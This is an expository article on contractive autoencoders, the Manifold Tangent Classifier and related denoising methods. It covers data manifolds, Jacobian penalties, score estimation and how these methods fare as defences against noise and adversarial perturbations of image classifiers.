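# Contractive autoencoders and manifold tangent classifiers as defences against input perturbations

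## Data manifolds, tangent directions and perturbations

A contractive autoencoder (CAE) is a neural network that learns features from unlabelled data, with a training penalty that makes the features less sensitive to small changes in the input. The penalty applies equally to every kind of change, but the network must also reconstruct its training examples from the features, so the features stay sensitive to the few kinds of change that distinguish one example from another. The Manifold Tangent Classifier (MTC) is built on such features. A procedure extracts those few kinds of change from the trained network, and further training makes the classifier's output insensitive to them. Researchers at the University of Montreal developed both methods in 2011, and *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, by Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, reported record results with them among classifiers that use no built-in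 knowledge of the task. Later researchers tried the same ideas as defences against perturbed inputs, whether the perturbation comes from a noisy sensor or from someone trying to make the classifier fail.

### The data manifold

MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, stores each digit as a 28 × 28 grid of grey values, so each image is a point in a 784-dimensional space. Nearly every point in that space looks like television static. Handwritten digits occupy a thin, curved part of it, because a writer can vary only a limited number of things, such as slant, stroke thickness, loop size and position on the page.

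A manifold is a set that looks flat at close range, as the Earth's surface does to somebody standing on it. Its dimension is the number of independent directions you can move in without leaving it. The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that real inputs lie near a curved, low-dimensional set, called the data manifold. Machine learning researchers use the word "manifold" loosely. In *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012) require only that the probability density fall off sharply away from the manifold, and they allow it to have several disconnected pieces of different dimensions.

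The dimension of a data manifold can be estimated from the distances between neighbouring points, because on a surface of dimension $d$ the number of data points within a radius $r$ grows roughly as $r^d$. Using this method, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated that MNIST has between 7 and 13 dimensions, depending on how many neighbours they used. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they estimated 26 to 43 dimensions, compared with 150,528 pixel values per image. These figures are probably too low. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, showed that the common estimators underestimate dimension, and that the error grows quickly with the true dimension. For MNIST, however, other methods give similar results, with estimates of 9 and of at most 10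 collected in *Partially Linear Autoencoders for Manifold Learning and Dimensionality Reduction* (2026).

The manifold hypothesis remains contested. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) proves that any finite set of points, with any distances between them, fits almost without distortion on some smooth two-dimensional surface, if the surface can be as convoluted as necessary. Saying that data lie near a smooth low-dimensional manifold therefore excludes almost nothing unless one also limits how sharply the manifold bends. The methods here need such a limit in practice, because a direction learned at one image is of little use at the next if the manifold turns between them. The hypothesis also does not hold for every kind of data. The statistical tests in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (2025) reject a smooth manifold for the vectors that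 language models use to represent pieces of text.

Classification needs the further assumption that different classes lie near different manifolds, with sparsely populated space between them. Rifai and colleagues call this the manifold hypothesis for classification. Brown, Caterini and colleagues illustrate it with digits in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022). One can probably deform any 2 into any other 2 through a series of images that are all 2s, but the route from a 2 to an 8 passes through images that are neither. They tested the idea with image generators that cannot represent disconnected sets. On MNIST, training a separate generator for each class improved a standard error score for image quality from 19.1 to 13.5 with the same amount of computing, while splitting the data at random worsened it to 23.7. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a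 hundred classes, training separate generators by class worsened the score, which they attribute to having too few images per class.

### Tangent and normal directions

Shifting a handwritten 3 to the right by a small fraction $t$ of a pixel changes each grey value by about $t$ times the difference between its left-hand neighbour and itself. In a 28 × 28 image, these 784 differences form a vector, and the shifted image is roughly the original plus $t$ times that vector. The vector is a tangent direction, which means that a small change along it keeps the input on the data manifold to first order. Slightly rotating the digit or thickening its stroke gives other tangent directions. Because the manifold curves, a straight step along a tangent direction drifts off it by an amount that grows with the square of the step, so a long step produces a smeared double image instead of a shifted 3.

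A normal direction is at right angles to all the tangent directions at a point, and moving along it takes the input off the manifold. If the manifold of digits has 13 dimensions, each image has 13 independent tangent directions and 771 normal ones. Random pixel noise spreads its energy evenly over all 784 directions, so on average less than 2 percent of its squared length is tangent. Bengio and colleagues also depict random corruption as pushing examples almost perpendicularly away from the manifold.

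Any small perturbation $\delta$ splits into a tangent part and a normal part, $\delta = \delta_T + \delta_N$. A perturbed input is on-manifold if it stays on the data manifold and off-manifold otherwise. The counting argument for noise does not apply to an attacker, who chooses $\delta$ deliberately and may put all of it into a few directions. Experiments are needed to determine which directions attacks actually take.

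### Reading directions out of a network

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its own input. An encoder turns the input $x$ into a list of features $h(x)$, and a decoder $g$ turns the features back into a reconstruction $r = g(h(x))$. Rifai and colleagues used the encoder

$$h(x) = s(Wx + b),$$

where $W$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b$ a vector of learned offsets and $s$ a function that squashes each number into the range from 0 to 1. The reconstruction error measures how far $r$ is from $x$, for example as $\|x - r\|^2$, and training adjusts the weights to make its total over the training set small. An autoencoder with more features than pixels could do this by copying, and would learn nothing about digits. Older designs prevented copying with a narrow layer of few features. The CAE prevents it with a penalty on the squared size of the encoder's Jacobian.

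The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the features with respect to the input. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $\partial h_i / \partial x_j$, the rate at which feature $i$ changes as pixel $j$ changes. For a small perturbation,

$$h(x + \delta) \approx h(x) + J(x)\,\delta .$$

With 1,000 features and 784 pixels the matrix has 784,000 entries, too many to interpret one by one. The singular value decomposition (SVD) puts them in order. It factors the matrix as

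$$J(x) = \sum_k \sigma_k\, a_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots \ge 0,$$

where the $v_k$ are input directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, the $a_k$ are the matching directions in feature space, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ are strengths of response. A step of length 0.01 along $v_k$ moves the features by $0.01\,\sigma_k$: by 0.03 if the singular value is 3, by 0.0001 if it is 0.01. The squared size of the whole Jacobian, which the CAE penalises, is the sum of the squared singular values.

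The MTC uses the leading singular vectors of a trained encoder to estimate the tangent directions of the data. Singular vectors are a property of the network rather than the data, so even an untrained network has leading ones, though they carry no information about digits. If an encoder had captured the manifold perfectly, its singular values would be positive along tangent directions and zero along normal ones. Real encoders have some large values and many small ones, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. Rifai and colleagues displayed the leading singular vectors for MNIST as images and found that they mostly resemble small shifts and rotations.

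### Nuisance and adversarial perturbations

A nuisance perturbation is a change, such as noise, blur or a new camera, that is irrelevant to the label and that no attacker has chosen. An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make a model err. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls the use of such changes against a deployed model an evasion attack, and traces examples against spam filters back to 2004. Work on deep networks started later, when Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found hardly perceptible changes that made image classifiers fail. Some of the same changes also fooled other networks trained on different data. The CAE and the MTC had appeared two years earlier. The MTC experiments measure accuracy on ordinary test data and involve no attacker, so any resistance to attack would be a by-product of the method.

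The size of a perturbation $\delta$ is usually measured in one of two ways. The L2 size is its ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$. The L-infinity size is the largest change to any single pixel, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|$. On a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, changing every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L-infinity size of 0.1 and an L2 size of 2.8. Turning one black pixel white gives a size of 1 by both measures. Neither measure distinguishes tangent from normal directions, so an attacker limited only by size can use both kinds of direction.

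Perturbations chosen by an attacker do far more damage than random ones of the same size. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attribute this to the largely linear behaviour of neural networks in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Suppose an output depends on 784 pixels with weights of equal magnitude $w$ and mixed signs, and each pixel may change by $\epsilon$. Random changes mostly cancel, so the output typically moves by about $28\,\epsilon w$. An attacker who matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight moves the output by $784\,\epsilon w$, 28 times as far. Good results under random noise are therefore weak evidence of robustness to attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) similarly note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a million random trials have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure in a system that fails one time in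 a billion.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attacker may add any perturbation $\delta$ with $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a fixed budget. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity size and 0.5 in L2. Some experiments instead report the average or median, over the test set, of the smallest distortion that changes the model's answer. Nobody can compute robust accuracy or the smallest distortion exactly for a large network, so researchers run attacks and report what the attacks achieve. These results can only overestimate robustness, and weaker attacks overestimate it more.

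The usual comparison is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the model their correct labels. It improves robustness but tends to lower accuracy on clean inputs. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 robust models with ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower on average, depending on the benchmark. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison reached 93.6 percent clean accuracy and 75.28 percent robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

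Those robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, ran it on more than 50 published models and got lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models. They proposed it as a minimum test. A stricter test is an adaptive attack, designed with knowledge of the whole defended system. It is the fair test because a real attacker can study a defence before attacking it. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) fitted attacks to 24 defences, and on 10 of them these attacks produced between 3.0 and 50.8 percent more adversarial examples than AutoAttack.

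Robustness tests of contractive models need particular care. Most attacks follow the derivative of the model's error with respect to the input, so a method that shrinks derivatives can make them fail even though adversarial examples still exist nearby. Croce and Hein show this with a CIFAR-10 defence whose derivatives had vanished for almost every pixel. The attack worked again once they divided the network's final scores by a constant, which changes none of its decisions.

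### What a defender can restrict

The attacker chooses the perturbation and the defender controls only the model, so no defence can literally restrict perturbations to the directions that the data support. Several defences are still described as having this aim, and the description can mean three different things.

The defender can make the features insensitive to directions normal to the data manifold, so that $J(x)\,n \approx 0$ for every normal direction $n$, where $J(x)$ is the Jacobian of the features. Contraction is meant to achieve this. Pixel noise then barely changes the features, but a tangent perturbation still changes them.

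(b) The defender can make the classifier's output $o(x)$ insensitive to supported directions. During training, the MTC adds a penalty that aims for $\frac{\partial o}{\partial x}\,u \approx 0$ for every tangent direction $u$. This relies on the class version of the manifold hypothesis, which says that each class has its own manifold, so a small move along it should not change the label. The penalty does not constrain the normal directions. Contraction and tangent penalties therefore suppress sensitivity to opposite sets of directions, and an attacker may use whichever set is not suppressed.

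(c) The defender can move the input back onto the manifold before classifying it, replacing $x + \delta$ with a nearby point that looks like real data. A denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild clean examples from corrupted ones, does roughly this. According to Bengio and colleagues, its output is a nearby point of higher probability density. This correction can remove the normal part of a perturbation, but the tangent part remains because an input moved along the manifold is still on it. The correction is also differentiable, so an adaptive attacker can search for a perturbation that still changes the label after the correction.

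## How a contractive autoencoder learns which directions to keep

A contractive autoencoder must learn the tangent directions from unlabelled inputs. It keeps a direction in its features if ignoring that direction would increase the reconstruction error by more than it would reduce the contraction penalty. For a network with purely linear units, a short calculation gives the exact threshold.

### The training objective

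Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), who introduced the CAE in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, train the network to minimise

$$\sum_{x \in D} \Big( L(x, r(x)) + \lambda\, \|J(x)\|_F^2 \Big),$$

where $D$ is the training set, $L$ the reconstruction error and $J(x)$ the Jacobian of the encoder. The squared Frobenius norm $\|J\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the entries of $J$. The constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\lambda = 0$ gives a plain autoencoder. For $L$ one can use the squared error or, when pixel values lie between 0 and 1, the cross-entropy $-\sum_j [x_j \log r_j + (1 - x_j)\log(1 - r_j)]$, which is also smallest when the reconstruction equals the input.

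With a sigmoid layer, the penalty is cheap to compute. The sigmoid $s(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ has slope $s(1 - s)$, so row $i$ of the Jacobian is simply row $i$ of the weight matrix multiplied by $h_i(1 - h_i)$. Therefore

$$\|J(x)\|_F^2 = \sum_i \big[h_i(1 - h_i)\big]^2 \sum_j W_{ij}^2 .$$

Computing the contractive penalty takes time proportional to the number of pixels times the number of features, about the same as computing the reconstruction error.

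This formula holds only for a single layer. In a deeper encoder, the Jacobian is a product of matrices, one per layer, and its squared norm no longer splits into a sum over units. Early work on CAEs trained single layers and stacked them. *DREG* (2026) adapts the idea to whole networks with a separate penalty at each layer. Like the single-layer formula, this penalty combines the slope of each unit with the size of its row of weights.

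### Why some directions survive

If the penalty were the only training objective, the best encoder would output the same features for every input, because a constant function has a Jacobian of zero. The need to reconstruct the input prevents this. Suppose the training set contains two images of the same 3, one slightly more slanted than the other. If both had the same features, the decoder would produce the same picture for both and get at least one wrong, so the features have to respond to slant. But no two training images differ by a particular pattern of television static, so an encoder that ignores the pattern reconstructs the training set just as well and has a smaller penalty.

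Since the penalty is the same in every direction, only the reconstruction term distinguishes between directions. Rifai, Bengio and colleagues (2012) explain in *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* that this term preserves sensitivity to movements from one likely input to another. A second CAE trained to reconstruct the features of a first likewise stays sensitive to the directions the first one kept, because ignoring them would raise its reconstruction error. To make a second layer ignore these directions, Rifai and colleagues had to add another penalty, on how much its features change after a random step along the first layer's leading directions.

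### A linear example

If the encoder uses the identity instead of the sigmoid, then $h = Wx$. With tied weights, the decoder uses the transpose of the encoder's weights, so $r = W^{\top}Wx$. We assume that the data have mean zero and that there are at least as many features as input dimensions. The encoder's Jacobian is $W$ at every input, so the penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights. This is weight decay, a standard way of keeping weights small, so a linear CAE is the same model as a linear autoencoder with weight decay.

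Now take one of the principal directions of the data, the perpendicular axes along which the data vary independently of one another, and let $v$ be the variance along it. At the optimum, $W^{\top}W$ multiplies the component of the input along this direction by some gain $p$. A gain of 1 means perfect reconstruction and a gain of 0 means that the network discards the component. The reconstruction misses a fraction $1 - p$ of the component, and the penalty contributes $\lambda p$, because $p$ is also the squared length of the encoder's response to a unit step. The expected loss along this direction is

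$$v(1 - p)^2 + \lambda p .$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives $p = 1 - \lambda/(2v)$. A squared length cannot be negative, so the solution is

$$p = \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\lambda}{2v}\Big).$$

With $\lambda = 0.1$, a direction of variance 1 has a gain of 0.95. For a direction of variance 0.01, the bracketed expression is $-4$, so the gain is 0. The encoder does not respond to any direction with variance below $\lambda/2 = 0.05$. A step of length 0.1 along the first direction moves the features by about 0.097, while the same step along the second does not move them.

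Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) prove a general version in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*. They penalise the encoder and decoder weights separately, which doubles the total penalty when the two are equal, so their gain is $1 - \lambda/v$ and their cutoff is $\lambda$. They also prove that this penalty makes the encoder and decoder weights transposes of each other, even though the weights are not tied. Collecting more data does not make the autoencoder keep a direction below the cutoff, because the cutoff applies to variance, not to the number of examples.

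This calculation does not use labels. Suppose that two equally common classes sit at $+0.1$ and $-0.1$ along some direction and that nothing else distinguishes them. The variance along that direction is 0.01, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the encoder erases the only information that separates the classes. It preserves almost all of a lighting difference with variance 1, whether or not lighting is related to the label. The result also depends on the choice of units, since multiplying the informative coordinate by 10 raises its variance to 1 and its gain to 0.95.

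Contraction thus finds tangent directions only to the extent that they have high variance and normal directions have low variance. If the data manifold is thin and $\lambda/2$ lies between the tangent and normal variances, the linear encoder separates the two kinds of direction perfectly. But a tangent direction along which the data vary only slightly, such as one that opens a small gap and turns one character into another, can still fall below this cutoff.

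### What sigmoid units add

A linear encoder has the same Jacobian everywhere, so it can only keep one fixed set of directions. A curved manifold needs different directions at different inputs. For example, shifting a 1 changes different pixels than shifting an 8. Sigmoid units let the directions vary because row $i$ of $W$ is scaled in the Jacobian by $h_i(1 - h_i)$, which depends on the input. Different rows therefore contribute most for different images.

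A linear unit can reduce its response to small input changes only by having smaller weights, but a sigmoid unit can also do so by saturating, which means that its output is close to 0 or 1. The sigmoid's slope, $h(1 - h)$, is greatest, at 0.25, when the output $h$ is 0.5, and falls towards zero as $h$ approaches 0 or 1. At an output of 0.95 the slope is 0.0475, and because the penalty squares the slope, the unit adds less than 4 percent of what it would add at 0.5 with the same weights. A unit can therefore have large weights and switch from 0 to 1 between one kind of digit and another, yet hardly respond to small changes around either.

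Saturation also connects the CAE to sparse autoencoders, which keep most features close to zero for each input. A sigmoid feature near zero lies on the flat part of its curve, so a sparse encoder is likely to be contractive even though its objective contains no derivative term. *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025) extends the comparison to units that output exactly zero when inactive, where their derivatives are also zero. It treats plain, sparse and contractive autoencoders as variants of one scheme that combines reconstruction error with some pressure towards local contraction. In a plain autoencoder with a narrow layer of $k$ features, the pressure comes from the architecture, since the Jacobian can respond to at most $k$ independent directions.

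The penalty on the encoder needs tied weights to be effective. Without them, dividing all the encoder weights of the linear network by 100 and multiplying all the decoder weights by 100 would reduce the penalty by a factor of 10,000 without changing the reconstruction or the features' relative sensitivity to noise. With tied weights, shrinking the encoder weights also shrinks the decoder weights, which makes the reconstruction worse.

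The nonlinearity has a drawback when training examples are sparse. Alain and Bengio (2012) sketch an extreme case in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*. Three training points lie on a line, and a strongly contracted reconstruction function looks like a staircase, level around each point and steep between them. It reconstructs all three points well but, near each one, barely responds to movement along the line, the only direction in which the data vary. Reconstruction therefore reliably protects a tangent direction only where neighbouring examples are too close together for the function to level off around each one.

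### Singular values and contraction curves

Rifai and colleagues checked whether their encoders had become selective by computing the singular values of the Jacobian at held-out validation images and averaging the results. On CIFAR-bw, a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, the CAE had fewer large singular values than the other models, and its values fell more steeply. Denoising autoencoders came second, while plain autoencoders, with or without weight decay, showed no such concentration. One would expect a steep spectrum from an encoder that had captured the manifold, but the spectrum cannot confirm this because it shows only how many directions the encoder responds to, not whether they are tangent to the data.

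The Jacobian describes how the features change only for very small steps, so Rifai et al. also measured contraction over larger distances. They paired each validation image with random points at a distance $r$ and divided the distance between the two sets of features by $r$. A graph of this ratio against $r$ is called a contraction curve. A constant ratio would mean that the encoder had merely rescaled its input. For plain autoencoders, the ratio falls steadily as $r$ grows because more units saturate. For the CAE, it starts low, rises to a peak at about the greatest distance between any two training examples, and then falls. The strongest contraction is therefore close to the data, where the penalty applies. The Gaussian denoising autoencoder was the only other model whose ratio did not simply fall with distance.

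Random steps are almost entirely normal to the manifold, so these curves mostly describe movement off it and show little about the few directions an attacker would pick.

### Single-layer results

Rifai and colleagues used the CAE to pretrain a classifier. They first trained a layer of 1,000 sigmoid features on unlabelled images, with tied weights and the cross-entropy error. They then added a randomly initialised output layer and trained the whole network with labels, a step called fine-tuning. They chose settings such as $\lambda$ by classification error on the validation images after fine-tuning. The technical report behind the paper, *Learning invariant features through local space contraction* by Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011), lists 50,000 training, 10,000 validation and 10,000 test images for MNIST.

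The experiments compared the contractive autoencoder (CAE) with a plain autoencoder, an autoencoder with weight decay, and two denoising autoencoders. One denoising autoencoder learned to remove Gaussian noise, and the other to restore pixels randomly set to zero (masking noise). The MNIST comparison also included a restricted Boltzmann machine, an older probabilistic model with the same form of encoder. The table gives each model's average Jacobian norm and share of saturated units (those with outputs below 0.05 or above 0.95) before fine-tuning, and its test error afterwards.

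| Model | MNIST error | Jacobian norm (10⁻⁴) | Saturated | CIFAR-bw error | Jacobian norm (10⁻⁵) | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAE | 1.14% | 0.73 | 86% | 47.86% | 2.40 | 86% |
| Denoising, Gaussian | 1.18% | 0.86 | 18% | 54.81% | 4.94 | 20% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machine | 1.30% | 2.50 | 79% | – | – | – |
| Denoising, masking | 1.57% | 7.87 | 68% | 49.03% | 4.85 | 81% |
| Weight decay | 1.68% | 5.00 | 13% | 55.03% | 34.9 | 23% |
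| Plain | 1.78% | 17.5 | 50% | 55.47% | 44.9 | 23% |

The CAE misclassifies 64 fewer of the 10,000 MNIST test images than the plain autoencoder, and its error rate on CIFAR-bw is more than 7 percentage points lower. On MNIST it beats the Gaussian denoising autoencoder by four images, a difference well within chance. Its closest competitor on CIFAR-bw is the denoising autoencoder with masking noise, whose error rate is just over one percentage point higher.

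Rifai and colleagues point out that the Jacobian norm correlates strongly with the test error. The CAE's norm is 24 times smaller than the plain autoencoder's on MNIST and 19 times smaller on CIFAR-bw, and the ranking by norm almost matches the ranking by error. With five or six models per dataset, this evidence is suggestive at best. The norm also cannot be the whole explanation, because the two denoising autoencoders on CIFAR-bw have nearly equal norms, 4.85 and 4.94, but their errors differ by almost 6 points.

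Saturation alone does not explain the results. The two best CIFAR-bw models have more than 80 percent of their units saturated, but on MNIST the Gaussian denoising autoencoder nearly matches the CAE with only 18 percent saturated. Because so few of the denoising autoencoder's units are on the flat parts of their activation curves, its small Jacobian must come mainly from small weights.

The penalty applies only while the network learns from unlabelled images. Fine-tuning then changes all the weights to reduce classification error, with no contraction term, and can restore sensitivity to directions that the CAE had suppressed. This helps when a suppressed direction carries information about the label. It also matters for any claim about robustness, because the Jacobian norms in the table are those of the encoder before fine-tuning, not of the finished classifier.

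### Penalising changes in the Jacobian

The CAE penalty applies only at the training points. An encoder's Jacobian could be small at an image but large a short distance away, so slightly larger perturbations would still change the features substantially. The leading directions could also change sharply between neighbouring images, and then they could not describe a smooth manifold.

Rifai, Mesnil and colleagues (2011) address this in *Higher Order Contractive Auto-Encoder* by also penalising the encoder's second derivatives, which measure how fast the Jacobian changes. With 1,000 features and 784 pixels there are about 615 million of them per image, so computing them directly is out of the question. The CAE+H instead compares the Jacobian at $x$ with the Jacobian at a nearby random point:

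$$\sum_{x \in D} \Big( L(x, r(x)) + \lambda \|J(x)\|_F^2 + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\, \|J(x) - J(x + \epsilon)\|_F^2 \Big),$$

where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the new term. For small noise, $J(x + \epsilon) - J(x)$ is roughly the matrix of second derivatives applied to $\epsilon$, so the average squared difference is roughly $\sigma^2$ times the sum of all the squared second derivatives. Training does not compute the average exactly. At each update it draws a few random points around each example and uses the closed form for the Jacobian at each of them.

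In the linear network the additional term is always zero, because the Jacobian never changes. In a sigmoid network the term discourages units from leaving saturation abruptly just beyond the training points. According to Rifai and colleagues, it extends robustness further from each sample and favours manifolds that bend less. They also report that features from the CAE+H initialise deep networks significantly better than earlier methods did. The Manifold Tangent Classifier uses the CAE+H.

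### Denoising and the score

A denoising autoencoder, which learns to recover a clean $x$ from a corrupted $x + \epsilon$, has no explicit penalty on derivatives. For small Gaussian noise, however, its objective turns out to contain a contraction penalty. Approximating the reconstruction by $r(x + \epsilon) \approx r(x) + J_r(x)\,\epsilon$, where $J_r$ is the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction, and averaging the squared error over the noise gives

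$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\|x - r(x + \epsilon)\|^2 \approx \|x - r(x)\|^2 + \sigma^2 \|J_r(x)\|_F^2 .$$

The terms linear in $\epsilon$ vanish because the noise has mean zero. A term involving second derivatives of the reconstruction is negligible when the reconstruction is already close to the input. Denoising with small noise is therefore contraction with $\lambda = \sigma^2$, applied to the encoder and decoder together. Alain and Bengio call a model that directly minimises the right-hand side a reconstruction contractive autoencoder.

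In their technical report, Rifai and colleagues give two reasons for penalising only the encoder. First, a classifier uses only the encoder, so making the decoder less sensitive doesn't help the classifier. Second, $J_r$ is the product of the decoder's and the encoder's Jacobians, so training can reduce it by flattening the decoder, which makes good reconstruction harder.

The two penalties also treat weak directions differently. In the linear example, contraction of the whole reconstruction replaces $\lambda p$ in the loss with $\sigma^2 p^2$, and the best gain becomes $v/(v + \sigma^2)$. With $\sigma^2 = 0.1$, a direction of variance 1 has a gain of 0.91 and a direction of variance 0.01 has a gain of 0.09. This penalty shrinks weak directions but never removes them, whereas the tied-weight CAE sets the weaker of the two to exactly zero. Kim, Ye and Kim (2026) show in *MaDeL* that a narrow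 layer restores the sharp cutoff. If a linear denoising autoencoder has $n$ features, with $n$ no larger than the dimension of the manifold, the best encoder responds only to the $n$ directions of highest variance. For curved manifolds they prove the same result locally, to leading order as the noise and the neighbourhood shrink. They also train a second encoder to predict the noise instead of the clean input. Its gain is $\sigma^2/(v + \sigma^2)$, so it responds most to the directions that the first encoder suppresses.

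Training with noise can produce both kinds of contraction at once. *Noise-Regularized Training for Learned Image Compression* (2026) analyses networks that compress images and finds that noise during training acts locally as penalties on both the encoder's Jacobian and the Jacobian of the whole reconstruction. The encoder penalty weights some features more heavily than others, unlike the CAE's penalty.

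Alain and Bengio went on to ask what the reconstruction reveals about the data. If $p(x)$ is now the probability density of the data, the score is the gradient of $\log p(x)$ and points towards more probable inputs. They proved that the best possible reconstruction satisfies

$$r(x) - x = \sigma^2\, \frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial x} + o(\sigma^2) \quad \text{as } \sigma \to 0,$$

where $o(\sigma^2)$ stands for terms that become negligible compared with $\sigma^2$. The result holds both for denoising with Gaussian noise and for contraction of the whole reconstruction. In the denoising case the reason is simple. Given a noisy point, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the clean points that could have produced it. More of those points lie on the side where the data are denser, so the average shifts in that direction.

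The same theorem gives the Jacobian of the reconstruction as approximately the identity plus $\sigma^2$ times the matrix of second derivatives of $\log p$. The density hardly changes along the manifold, so the reconstruction moves almost exactly as the input does, but the density falls off sharply across the manifold, so there the reconstruction moves less than the input. On this basis, Bengio and colleagues suggest that regularised autoencoders perform a kind of score matching, which fits the gradient of the log density instead of the density itself.

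Alain and Bengio confirmed the formula numerically for a one-dimensional density. Their estimates approached the true score as $\sigma$ fell from 1.00 to 0.06. They also trained a denoising autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units on 10,000 points along a spiral in the plane. The vectors $r(x) - x$ pointed towards the nearest arm of the spiral, though the published plots show only the two most visually appealing of several training runs. The vectors also shrank to zero halfway between two arms, where there are no data, because the pulls towards each arm cancel. A small reconstruction error therefore does not guarantee that an input is likely.

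### Where the small-noise argument stops holding

The theorem assumes squared error and contraction of the whole reconstruction. It does not directly cover the CAEs in the MNIST experiments, which used cross-entropy and contracted only the encoder. Alain and Bengio expect similar behaviour from regularised autoencoders in general. Their intuition is that any such model balances accuracy at the training points against flatness around them. The linear example partly supports this. For Gaussian data of variance $v$, the score is $-x/v$, and the tied-weight CAE gives $r - x = -\lambda x/(2v)$, exactly $\lambda/2$ times the score. When the variance is below the cutoff, the gain is zero and the relation fails, because $r - x$ is then $-x$ however small the variance.

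The noise must also be small compared with the thickness of the manifold. For Gaussian data, the denoising gain $v/(v + \sigma^2)$ gives an estimated score of $-x/(v + \sigma^2)$, which is the score of the data with the noise added. With a noise variance of 0.01, the estimate along a tangent direction of variance 1 is within 1 percent of the truth. Along a normal direction of variance 0.0001, it still points towards the manifold but is about 100 times too small, because its length depends mostly on the noise. Alain and Bengio observed this effect in an experiment with a one-dimensional manifold in ten dimensions. If the data lay exactly on a manifold, the density would be zero everywhere else and the score there would not exist, so their theorem for the contractive version requires a density that is positive everywhere.

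If the noise is very small, however, the autoencoder is trained on almost no inputs away from the manifold, so nothing determines its output there. In one of Alain and Bengio's spiral experiments, the vectors were well behaved close to the data but erratic further away, and they warn that such a field can lead inputs to a false resting point where there are no data. Training with larger noise usually removed the problem. Correcting perturbed inputs thus requires noise at least as large as the perturbations, but the formula for the score is accurate only for noise much smaller than the thickness of the manifold. Alain and Bengio call the reliance on vanishing noise "troubling" and point to *Generalized Denoising Auto-Encoders as Generative Models* (2013) as a possible way round it.

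### What a local penalty leaves undetermined

The penalties described so far apply only close to the training points, so they don't prevent two distant parts of the manifold from having nearly the same features. A classifier that receives only the features cannot tell such inputs apart. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* that these collisions are a main reason why autoencoders with derivative penalties perform worse in practice than in theory. The decoder has to change abruptly wherever two regions overlap, and training often gets stuck in a poor solution.

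One study compared how well ten kinds of autoencoder, including the CAE, preserved the shape of a dataset. The CAE did better than a plain autoencoder on every measure, with an average rank of 5.8 against 7.8 for keeping neighbours together and 5.5 against 7.2 for reconstruction. Classifiers trained on the CAE's features ranked second of the ten. But on the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions, the CAE and the other methods that rely only on derivative penalties failed to unroll it correctly.

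These tests compress the data into very few features, often two, so different inputs are likely to collide, meaning that they get the same features. Collisions are less likely in the 1,000-feature encoders of 2011. Rifai and colleagues show in the MTC paper that two inputs have identical features in a single sigmoid layer only if $W$ maps their difference to zero, which reconstruction training discourages. Two different inputs can still have almost the same features if they saturate the same units in the same way.

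Zhan and colleagues also tested whether the learned features depend on how the data are sampled. They rotated and rescaled a single handwritten 3 and trained each model twice, once on evenly spaced angles and once on a set where some ranges of angles were far more common than others. Only their method arranged the images the same way both times. The linear example suggests that a CAE would be sensitive to sampling, because variance is a property of the sample. If a collection contains few slanted digits, the variance along the slant direction is low, and an encoder trained on it may discard slant as noise.

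CAEs are still used for compact representations. *COLA* (2025) helps a model learn new tasks in sequence by storing and retrieving adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. It uses CAEs with $\lambda = 0.0001$ because they were consistently more stable than alternatives such as variational autoencoders, which encode each input as a probability distribution.

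## Contractive features under noise and other nuisance variation

Small random noise is the perturbation that the contraction penalty measures most directly. If every pixel receives independent Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the features move by about $J(x)\,\delta$, and the average squared length of this movement is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J(x)\,\delta\|^2 = \sigma^2\,\|J(x)\|_F^2 ,$$

which is the CAE's penalty at $x$ times $\sigma^2/\lambda$. *Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) uses the same quantity to measure how strongly noise affects networks that predict the features of future observations. Training with added noise reduced it in every task, though the measurement holds only near the inputs tested and guarantees nothing further away.

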